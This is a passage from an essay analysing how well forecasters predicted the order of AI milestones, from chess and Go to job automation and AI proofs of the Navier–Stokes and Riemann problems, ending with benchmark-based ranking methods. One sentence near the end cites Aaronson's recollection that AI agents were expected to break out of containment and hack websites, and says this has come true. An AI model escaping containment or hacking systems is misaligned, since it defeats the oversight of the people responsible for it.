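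Ranking the benchmarks by how much they would improve is a harder test, and the result depends on the starting scores. Forecasters ordered three of the six pairs of benchmarks correctly when improvement is measured from the values in the table, which is no better than guessing. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench and about 24% on FrontierMath. Using those scores as the start raises the result to five of six. Four benchmarks are too few to establish whether forecasters can predict this ranking.

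The FrontierMath forecast was near-perfect partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancelled out. The median forecast from people who answered before the o3 announcement was too low, and o3 had already beaten it by the end of 2024. Those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI suspects that some respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend for Cybench, and that others expected labs to avoid publishing alarming scores. The starting value was also out of date, since the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% with another OpenAI model. Only 70% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result for Cybench, and only 58% did for revenue, compared with about 87% for SWE-bench.

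Forecasters did better on the order of OpenAI's risk ratings. They gave a 65% chance that a model would reach "medium" for autonomy during 2025, 60% for "medium" in cybersecurity, and 30% for "high" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's models reached the first two by April. They had not reached the "high" biological and chemical threshold by then, but Epoch AI judges that they did by the end of the year. So forecasters underestimated the biological risk but still put it in the right place, after the other two. (OpenAI changed its rating system that April, and Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the third question unresolved.)

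Forecasters badly misjudged which of two real-world measures would grow faster. They expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold and the share of Americans naming technology as the country's top problem to grow more than fourfold. Revenue grew more than sixfold, though the starting figure was a few months old, and the share naming technology rose by less than half. Epoch AI attributes the weaker forecasts of real-world effects partly to a shortage of good data to extrapolate from.

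## Which expected sequences failed before 2024, and which held?

The forecasts scored so far date from 2016 or later, but people were guessing at the order of AI capabilities long before then. Some of their guesses are famous because they failed. Successes are harder to find because hardly anyone writes about an order that turned out as expected, so we can't calculate a success rate from the historical record. But the early forecasters gave reasons, and some of those reasons have held up much better than others.

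### Chess without general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. He imagined one that turned down a game because it would rather discuss poetry. His view implies that general intelligence would arrive no later than unbeatable chess.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, showed that the order was wrong. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) describes how it took each legal move, worked through the possible replies and counter-replies for six or more steps, scored the resulting positions, and played the move that led to the best score. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, but it could do almost nothing else. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, points out that it couldn't answer "What is checkmate?"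 or work out whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

Davis, a computer scientist, wrote after an earlier match that Kasparov had won. He already considered Hofstadter's forecast disproved, and thought a slightly faster and better-tuned program of the same narrow kind might soon beat anyone. He remembered finding the forecast far-fetched even in 1979, but acknowledged that hindsight might be distorting his memory.

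Hofstadter probably erred in assuming that abilities which go together in people must go together in machines. A person who plays chess at that level can also hold a conversation, but the program didn't need to. According to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter later argued that Deep Blue's victory showed nothing about how people play chess. That is a fair point about human thought, but his forecast was still wrong.

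### Draughts, chess and Go

People got the rough order of the classic board games right. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *New Scientist* that Go would be even harder to program than chess, because its principles were more mysterious and depended more on judgment. Computers already played good draughts by then. Chinook won the world draughts title in 1994, Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016.

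Shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a century or more for a computer to beat people at Go. He was right that Go would come after chess, but it took only 19 years, so his estimate was too long by a factor of at least five.

The prediction that programs would master chess before Go was correct but easy to make. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical chess position and about 250 in Go, so anyone who knew that programs worked by searching through moves could rank the two games. Backgammon is an exception to the rule that games with fewer options are mastered first. It has hundreds of possible continuations at each turn because of the dice, yet a program that learned by playing against itself was close to the best human players in the early 1990s, before Deep Blue.

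### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers can easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests but struggle to see and move as well as a one-year-old, which people now call Moravec's paradox. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers encountered it. By 1965, programs could prove theorems in logic and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

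Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. We overlook how impressive it is to walk across a cluttered room because everyone can do it. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and acting in the physical world.

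Moravec says he reached this view "in hindsight", so the robot arms of the 1970s can't count as a successful prediction. Later events are a fairer test. They fit the paradox well on movement, since by 2023 language models could write a passable school essay but robots still couldn't fold laundry as well as a shop assistant. They fit it less well on perception, because sight and hearing also evolved long ago, yet machines were good at recognising images and speech in the 2010s, several years before they could write the essay.

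Moravec's own timetable is a stranger case, because it seems to ignore the paradox. He expected four generations of robots:

- 2000–2010: general-purpose robots that clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, following rigid programs
- 2010–2020: robots that learn from reward and punishment
- 2020–2030: robots that rehearse their actions in a simulated world
- 2030–2040: robots that also reason, with most of the abilities of a human being

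His forecast puts a competent household robot first, though it isn't quite a forecast that cooking would come before reasoning, because he expected ordinary AI programs to keep getting better at reasoning in the meantime. By 2023 no such robot was in ordinary use, although programs that learned from reward had been beating Go champions for years.

The timetable went wrong because Moravec thought the main obstacle was computing power. He estimated that the first generation of robots would need a billion operations per second. Desktop computers reached roughly that speed on schedule, around 2000, but the robots did not arrive.

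By 2000, Moravec's expectations had changed. He wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that if computers soon automated most work with information, people would still do construction, repair, cleaning and transport. This forecast of the order, made more than two decades before ChatGPT, has been mostly right so far.

### Dishwashers before writers

The best-known forecast in the opposite direction is *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), which estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. It put 47% of American employment at high risk, perhaps within a decade or two. It also described the probabilities as "a rough timeline", so its ranking is also a forecast of order. Computers would first replace most transport, office and factory workers. Progress would then slow while robots gradually became more dexterous, and jobs that depend on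 creativity and social skill would be automated last.

To build the ranking, Frey and Osborne met with machine learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They then described every occupation by nine measures from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. Three measures were about dexterity and cramped workspaces, two about creativity and four about social skills such as persuasion. They trained an algorithm on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702.

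The researchers tested the algorithm by training it on half of their labels and having it predict the other half. Its concordance with the held-out labels was about 0.89. But this shows only that the labels were consistent. The researchers had labelled dishwashers as automatable and fashion designers as not, and if those labels were wrong, the algorithm would repeat the mistake.

Ten years later, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated occupations by their exposure to language models. It counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without reducing quality. Its main measure gives half weight to tasks that would also need extra software. The table sets some of the human raters' scores beside the 2013 ranking, in which 1 is the job least likely to be automated and 702 the most likely.

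| Occupation | Probability of automation (2013) | Rank out of 702 | Exposure to language models (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 3.8% | 123 | 82.5% |
| Animal scientists | 6.1% | 147 | 77.8% |
| Public relations specialists | 18% | 201 | 80.6% |
| Survey researchers | 23% | 215 | 84.4% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 265 | 82.4% |
| Dishwashers | 77% | 424 | 0% |
| Motorcycle mechanics | 79% | 435 | 0% |
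| Stonemasons | 89% | 524 | 0% |
| Short-order cooks | 94% | 601 | 0% |

The first five are the occupations that the human raters considered most exposed. The last four come from a list of 34 with no exposed tasks, 33 of which also appear in the 2013 ranking. Pairing each of those 33 with each of the first five gives 165 pairs. Frey and Osborne expected the job with no exposed tasks to be automated first in 161 of them.

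Comparing only the two extremes makes Frey and Osborne's ranking look worse than it was. They gave tax preparers a 99% chance of automation, and Eloundou and colleagues' raters thought that language models, with suitable software, could speed up every task in that job. The two groups also agree about proofreaders and legal secretaries. Across all occupations, with other measures held constant, a job that Frey and Osborne scored 1 has an exposure score only about four percentage points lower than a job they scored 0. They were right about routine office work, and their big mistakes were about writing and manual work.

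Exposure is also different from automation. Frey and Osborne were forecasting when machines could do a whole job, and a writer's job isn't automated just because every task in it takes half as long. The 2023 study didn't cover robots, so its score of zero for dishwashers isn't evidence about whether robots could do that job. The order in which whole occupations become automatable is therefore still open, and the "decade or two" runs until 2033. But the expectation behind the ranking, that machines would wash dishes in ordinary kitchens before they could draft a press release, has already failed.

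Frey and Osborne's text is better than their ranking on this point. They wrote that robots' problems with perception and with handling irregular objects were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two. But the jobs they rated high-risk required more manual dexterity than the low-risk ones, with an average score of 36 against 22. Jobs that need skilled hands usually require less originality and persuasion, and the algorithm seems to have given more weight to those two traits than to dexterity. Its results also contradicted some of the researchers' own labels. They had marked waiters as not automatable, but the algorithm gave the job a 94% chance of automation.

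"The Future of Employment" (2013) argued that the main obstacle to automating creative work was that people would have to state their creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. Nobody managed this, but the reasoning failed because language models and image generators got around the obstacle by learning from enormous numbers of examples.

### Trucks and essays

Truck driving is the most familiar example of the same mistake. Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% chance of automation, against 3.8% for writers. They reasoned that a computer could drive more safely than a person because it can look in every direction at once and never gets distracted. In 2023, people still drove nearly all trucks, while students were already using ChatGPT to write their essays.

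This example depends on which milestone is used, however. Waymo had been running driverless taxis in part of Phoenix since 2020, so self-driving cars in a limited area came before the essay. Not everyone expected trucks first, either. The combined forecasts of AI researchers surveyed in 2016 correctly put a high-school essay before truck driving, but only by a year (2026 and 2027).

### Persuasion before general intelligence

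In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted on X that AI would surpass people at persuasion well before it surpassed them in general intelligence. An AI that was better than people at everything would by definition be better at persuading them, so the prediction could be wrong only about the size of the gap.

The evidence so far supports him. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. No AI was better than people at everything by the end of 2026, so the order has held, though nobody can measure the gap between the two milestones until the second arrives.

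Frey and Osborne had put persuasion in their last wave, noting that chatbots couldn't pass for human even in text-only conversations. Altman had an easier task because he was writing almost a year after ChatGPT came out, when machines were clearly fluent. His forecast still has some value, because a fluent machine can't necessarily outdo a professional.

### Why do some capabilities come early?

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters go wrong when they assume that future AI will be a better version of present AI. In the mid-2010s the leading systems were good at prediction, so economists described AI as a prediction machine. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil accepts that trends are a good guide for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't yet do,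 he recommends asking what makes them hard. The cases above can test several answers that people have given.

Moravec argued that the older a skill is in evolutionary terms, the harder it is to automate. This fits arithmetic, chess and laundry, as well as AI's early success in research mathematics since 2024. It doesn't fit image and speech recognition, and persuasion is also hard to reconcile with it, since our ancestors presumably influenced one another long before anyone did algebra. It also doesn't predict the order in which machines master recent skills. Chess and essay writing are both very recent by evolutionary standards, but machines mastered them about 25 years apart.

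Another answer is training data, which Frey and Osborne partly anticipated. Erdil quotes them as believing that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer who can write rules for every contingency. But they also wrote that computers were no longer limited to such rules, and that machines could do almost any task outside the bottlenecks if someone collected enough data. They described how translation software learns from United Nations documents, and foresaw algorithms that would learn to write programs from large databases of code. They cited an estimate that all the world's books contain about 480 terabytes of information, but didn't conclude that writing might be one of the tasks with the most data.

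The data explanation fits translation, essays, code and image recognition. It also fits the lag in robotics, because nobody has a comparable record of what hands do and feel. Chess is an exception, since Deep Blue won mainly by searching through moves rather than learning from examples. Driving is a partial exception, since self-driving trucks were late even though companies had collected a great deal of driving data.

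Some tasks have answers that a computer can check easily, so a system can practise them millions of times without a human marker. Frey and Osborne mentioned this too, writing that computers do well when the criteria for success "can readily be evaluated". This explains AI's success at board games, where the rules determine who won, and is a popular explanation for recent progress in mathematics and programming. But it would have led forecasters to expect AI to produce good essays and pictures late, because no simple program can judge their quality. Erdil thinks a clear test of success matters because it makes models easier to improve through reinforcement learning, in which they learn from rewards. If so, ease of checking may affect how quickly AI improves at a task more than when AI can first do it.

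The oldest of these explanations is computing power. Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared human vision with the PDP-10, a standard research computer. He calculated that the computer was 1.6 million times too slow, then reduced the factor to 100,000 because a program needn't apply every operation to every part of an image. He thought the gap could close within a decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that existing computers might be enough given better ideas, without which even a billion times more power might not help enough.

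Both sides turned out to be partly right. Today's language models would have been impossible on the computers of 1976, however good the ideas. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, a good guess about when AI would become impressive. But computing power explains the order of arrival best for draughts, chess and Go, and badly for robots. Erdil estimates that around 2023 the largest training runs passed 10²⁴ operations, about as many as a human brain performs in its first 30 years. A shortage of computing power therefore no longer explains why a machine can write an essay but can't tidy a bedroom.

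Finally, the harm mistakes cause and the price of machinery may have affected the order. A bad paragraph takes a few seconds to delete, while a bad lane change can kill someone. This is probably the best explanation for why essays came before trucks, but Frey and Osborne knew this and drew the opposite conclusion, so it looks more like an explanation learned from the delay than one that predicted it. It doesn't explain laundry, where a dropped shirt does no harm. The price of robots may help there. Frey and Osborne put the cost of a precise industrial robot with machine vision at $100,000 to $150,000, which is a lot to pay for help with housework. But price mostly affects when people adopt a machine, not whether anyone can build one.

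Erdil combines two of these ideas, expecting AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not made people especially efficient. On that basis, he disagreed in March 2025 with Eloundou and colleagues, who had found that jobs requiring science and critical thinking were less exposed to language models than others. Erdil expected the reverse in the long run, because scientific reasoning is a recent skill in evolutionary terms. Results in mathematics since then favour his view, although models were already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote.

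Many successful forecasts can't show which explanation is right, because several explanations predict the same order. Evolutionary age, data, checking and the harm errors cause all predict mathematics before plumbing. Publishable theorems and a bestselling novel, both on the 2016 survey's list, are a more informative pair. The data explanation predicts the novel first, because models have far more fiction than research mathematics to learn from, while the checking explanation predicts the theorems first, because a computer can check a formal proof but not a plot. The researchers surveyed in 2016 also expected the novel first, but it now looks as though the theorems may arrive before it.

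## Why did famous mathematical problems fall so early in the sequence?

The AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey expected solving a long-unsolved mathematics problem to be the last of 39 tasks that AI would achieve. AI solved one less than three years later, apparently before robots could do physical jobs that the same researchers had expected much sooner.

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it with the company's Claude model. By September, AI had also solved nearly all of the FrontierMath benchmark, with a best score of 94% according to Todd.

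Some of the forecasts that missed this were only a year old. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer questions about AI every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers 339 experts, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help solve one. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. Only 23% of the experts expected AI to have more or less solved FrontierMath by the end of 2030.

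Todd joined the panel that August. He was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, but forecast only 32% for the end of 2026. He gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize problem being solved by December 2027, slightly below the median expert's forecast.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | Matching the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 50% by 2051 | Feasible by July 2026 |
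| AI researchers, 2016 | Publishable theorems | 50% by 2066 | Arguably reached in 2026 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | A long-unsolved problem | 50% by about 2050 | September 2026 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | A long-unsolved problem | 50% by about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | A Millennium Prize problem, with AI at least helping substantially | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
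| Todd, 2025 | A Millennium Prize problem | 7% by December 2027 | September 2026 |

Some forecasts were closer. About a quarter of the panel's experts gave the breakthrough at least an even chance of happening by 2030. Todd also recalls that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted it in July 2025, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### The Olympiad came early too

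Forecasters had already underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, and subject specialists had given 8.6%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups also underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of contest problems for school students.

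Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had forecast the same event during a debate that began in late 2021 about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky, who expected jumps, gave at least a 16% chance of gold by 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance of gold and a 4% chance of AI solving the hardest problem on the exam.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but he gave the event only twice the probability Christiano did, and a single event like that is weak evidence for his wider view. The path to gold was also fairly smooth. Google DeepMind's systems had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, and the models that won gold in 2025 still couldn't solve the sixth and hardest problem. So Christiano was surprised more by the speed of progress than by how gradual or sudden it was.

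### Did the order hold within mathematics?

Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants within ten years, produce publishable theorems in 22, and solve a long-unsolved problem in 27. They were right that contests would come before famous problems, but they expected a gap of at least 17 years. The actual gap was 14 months measured from Olympiad gold, or two months measured from the perfect Olympiad scores of July 2026.

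A faster pace doesn't fully explain such a short gap, because it would shorten the waits for the Putnam and for a famous problem by the same factor. The forecast wait for a famous problem was at least 2.7 times the wait for the Putnam. Olympiad gold, which is somewhat easier than the Putnam task, came about 1.75 years after the survey. At that ratio, a famous problem would have fallen in mid-2028 at the earliest, but one fell almost two years before that. The discrepancy is larger if the calculation starts from the perfect scores. The respondents therefore seem to have underestimated the pace of AI in mathematics and also overestimated how much harder a famous problem is than a contest.

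The arrival of publishable theorems is harder to date. One strong candidate is an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI Just Solved a Problem That Stumped Mathematicians for 80 Years* dates OpenAI's announcement of the result to 20 May 2026. If one result of that quality counts as their arrival, publishable theorems came before Navier–Stokes, as forecast.

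But the survey task also requires the machine to come up with the theorems, and to do so routinely. Claude partly met this requirement in August 2026. Asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, it failed, but it raised a known lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic calls this an unintended byproduct of the request and reports that Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper.

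In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. That looks much more like routine production, though people had posed the problems. On a strict reading, AI solved the famous problem a month or more before it reached the milestone for publishable theorems, so the respondents had the last two milestones in the wrong order.

A strict reading also makes it doubtful that the famous problem counts as solved, because the task requires the machine to solve it "without more input from humans". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave the agents the solution to a related problem, encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used a coding tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on.

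The related problem may fit the task better. It asks whether the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can also produce infinite speeds. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents showed that they can, and OpenAI mentions no steering in that case. The result came only a few days before the Navier–Stokes solution, so the choice between the two problems hardly affects the date.

### Which easier-sounding tasks are still waiting?

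The forecast order was less accurate across domains. The 2023 respondents expected robots to assemble any LEGO set within ten years and to wire a new home within 17, both well before AI solved a famous problem. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated either by December 2026. The lack of a LEGO robot is weak evidence that nobody can make one yet, since few labs have a reason to try. The lack of a robot that can wire a house from a one-sentence instruction is stronger evidence, because it would be worth a lot of money.

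If machines can't wire houses, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hasn't arrived either, although the respondents had put it before the famous problem.

None of these physical tasks is badly overdue, however. The predicted order was wrong because mathematics arrived 24 years early, and the forecasts for robots may still prove accurate.

The ranking also looks better than the dates do. The respondents put the famous problem last, so it makes a correct pair with every task that machines managed first. Suppose that only laundry, LEGO and wiring were outstanding in September 2026. Then 35 of the 38 pairs are right. At the other extreme, all 18 tasks whose status is undecided from the 2016 list were outstanding, as well as wiring and publishable theorems, and only 18 pairs are right. (Both counts assume that AI could already do the five software and research tasks new to the 2023 survey, such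 as fine-tuning a language model.)

AI completed so many of the other tasks on the list in the same few years that the famous problem may have been among the last to be solved, even though it was solved decades early. It came early in the sequence mainly relative to physical work and HLMI.

### Solving one problem from a list

The wording of the task may explain some of this. The machine has to solve only one problem from the list, so the milestone is reached once it solves whichever is easiest for machines. If six problems each had an independent 5% chance of being solved by 2030, there would be a 26% chance that at least one of them was solved by then.

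HLMI, by contrast, arrives only when AI can do the hardest task. The respondents were therefore forecasting that AI would be able to do every task before it solved even one problem on a short list. They could easily have made this mistake if they pictured a typical Millennium Prize problem instead of the easiest one.

OpenAI took advantage of the choice by setting its agents to work on 1 September on every open Millennium Prize problem and some problems it considered easier. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that fluids always flow smoothly and others to prove that they don't. When the Euler solution came in, staff decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents there from the other Millennium problems. It would have been harder to predict when Navier–Stokes in particular would be solved than when any one of the famous problems would be, and the predicted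 date would probably have been later.

### Ten thousand agents

Labs can also spend far more on a famous problem than a university could. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that solved Navier–Stokes. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens (pieces of words) of output. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

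The survey's definition of "feasible" assumed a lab with top resources, so it allowed for running ten thousand copies of a system for a few days. But someone who thinks about a machine solving a Millennium Prize problem probably imagines a single artificial mathematician and wonders when it will be as good as the best human one, and may not consider running many copies at once.

Running many copies of an AI is much more useful in mathematics than in house wiring, because only one attempt has to succeed and then everybody has the proof. Each extra robot electrician needs a body, and adding more robots doesn't help if none of them can feed a cable through a wall.

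Large teams of agents can't be the main explanation, though, because many of the surprises didn't depend on them. The Euler problem took a hundredth as many agents as Navier–Stokes. The model had also improved. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time, and replaced it with a further-trained version during the work. The large team probably brought the Navier–Stokes solution forward by months, but the forecast was off by 24 years.

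### What did automatic proof checking change?

Ten thousand agents can produce many wrong proofs, so mathematicians need a way to recognise a correct one. They can now use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step of a proof.

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had accepted the proof. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own check at the University of Waterloo, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

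Lean clearly made it quicker to confirm that AI had reached the milestone, but it is less clear how much sooner Lean let AI reach it. The Navier–Stokes agents reached their solution after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra then needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. In that case, the formal check seems to have confirmed a finished argument rather than guided the search for it.

Lean probably mattered more for the Riemann hypothesis. *The Order We Assumed* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge explains that he set the line of attack, but the argument led into a branch of mathematics of which he has "little mastery". Near the end, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me." Without a mechanical check, he would have had to spend months or years learning the subject before he could responsibly announce the result.

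Checking may have helped most by letting models practise during training. If so, forecasters should have underestimated other checkable skills too, and they did on a set of hard programming problems that a computer marks by running the code. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected scores of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

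The same forecasters did better on questions that depend on how people behave. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. Most also correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. This contrast fits the checking explanation, but it could also arise because labs work hard on mathematics and programming, while economies change slowly whatever the labs do.

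Todd blames some of his errors on how he read trends. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether that would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath scores started at about 2%, so the early gains looked trivial. Mistakes like these would make forecast dates too late on any benchmark, so they don't explain why people put famous problems at the very end of the list.

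### Does new mathematics need general intelligence?

The belief that a machine would need general intelligence before it could have a really new idea does explain the forecasts. The respondents seem to have believed something close to this, since they expected HLMI to arrive before a machine solved the famous problem. Hofstadter had made a similar assumption about chess.

Many computer scientists used to believe that there would be plenty of warning signs before machines took over the world. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, he and many others used to say that AI agents would first break out of containment and hack websites, and then AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Prize problems. That would be the time to panic. Aaronson thinks these predictions have now come true, and he has little patience for people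 who respond by picking a new sign to wait for.

Todd held a weaker version of the belief. He thought there might be a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and "genuinely novel insights". But AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and solved a Millennium Prize problem by the end of the same month.

One could try to defend the belief by arguing that the famous problems needed less novelty than people had supposed, and there is some evidence for this. Scientific American traces the AI-assisted work on the Euler equations by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster to an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. Alpöge began his work on the Riemann hypothesis by combining two ideas he had seen in a simpler setting. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which contains most of what mathematicians have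 tried.

The mathematician Roman Sauer gives another example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's October release. His favourite trick, which he had used in a paper with a colleague, replaces a geometric space with an object from a different field. He found both the trick and the paper in OpenAI's solutions to two almost unrelated problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he is stunned.

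So at least some of the AI's creativity consisted of connecting existing ideas that no single person had put together. Human mathematicians do a lot of this too, and it would be odd to call it insight only when they do it. Some problems may need a wholly new theory and take longer to solve. But the survey asked only for a solution to one famous problem, by any method, and an AI that had read widely and could try thousands of combinations of ideas could find one without being good at everything else.

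Even people close to the work found it hard to predict where ideas would lead. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that when Anthropic announced the August result about the zeta function, it wrote that it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic may still be right, since the November proof could rest on different techniques, but a reader of the announcement would hardly have guessed that a proof was three months away.

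In February 2026, Zinner published a forecast in which AI had to pass some milestones before it could reach others. He now thinks that some of those milestones were only habits of human research, and that a machine can skip them. People normally have to understand an area of mathematics before they can prove something important in it. With the Riemann hypothesis, the checked proof came first, and mathematicians are still working out what it means. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of several AI models, runs to 265 pages, and as of 22 November it still relied on thirteen steps that it didn't prove in ordinary mathematical terms.

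*Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) uses the mathematician Terence Tao's distinction between "proof scarcity" and "proof abundance". While proofs of hard results were rare, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone understood the subject deeply. Forecasters who expected AI to solve such a problem only after HLMI were probably thinking of that understanding and the kind of mind that has it, but the task they were forecasting required only a proof.

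## Can benchmark data rank future capabilities better than judgment can?

The researchers who expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem last had to judge which tasks would be hard for machines. With benchmarks, which are standard tests run on many models, people can estimate difficulty from results instead. If a single scale of difficulty fits every task, sorting the tasks along it gives the order in which AI will master them, regardless of the speed of progress.

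### One scale of difficulty

The usual tool is item response theory, which comes from educational testing and allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the common two-parameter version, in which each question has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people near a given level of ability. For AI models and tasks, the formula is

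P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and s is the slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

Suppose tasks X, Y and Z have difficulties of 1, 1.5 and 2, and each has a slope of 4. A model with an ability of 1.5 succeeds at X 88% of the time, at Y 50% and at Z 12%. If the best models start with an ability of zero and gain 0.5 a year, they reach 50% success on X, Y and Z after two, three and four years. At half that pace they take four, six and eight years. The order doesn't change, for the same reason that a shared speed cancelled out in the earlier model.

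The order can change if the slopes differ. Suppose Y is a mixed bag of easy and very hard questions, so that success on it rises slowly, with a slope of 1. The ability that a model needs then depends on the success rate that counts as arrival:

| Success rate required | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.65 | 0.11 | 1.65 | Y, X, Z |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | X, Y, Z |
| 80% | 1.35 | 2.89 | 2.35 | X, Z, Y |

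Y comes first, second or last depending on how reliable the AI must be, even though the tasks and the models are the same. So a forecaster who uses this method can ignore the pace of progress, but has to specify the required reliability.

### Epoch AI's index

Most models have no score on most benchmarks, which makes it hard to put them all on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It links the benchmarks through the models that were tested on more than one. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, and a chain of such comparisons can connect two benchmarks that have almost no models in common.

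They chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the known scores, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary, so they set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. On this scale the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved at a fairly constant rate of about 0.55 a year, even though the method doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power that went into them.

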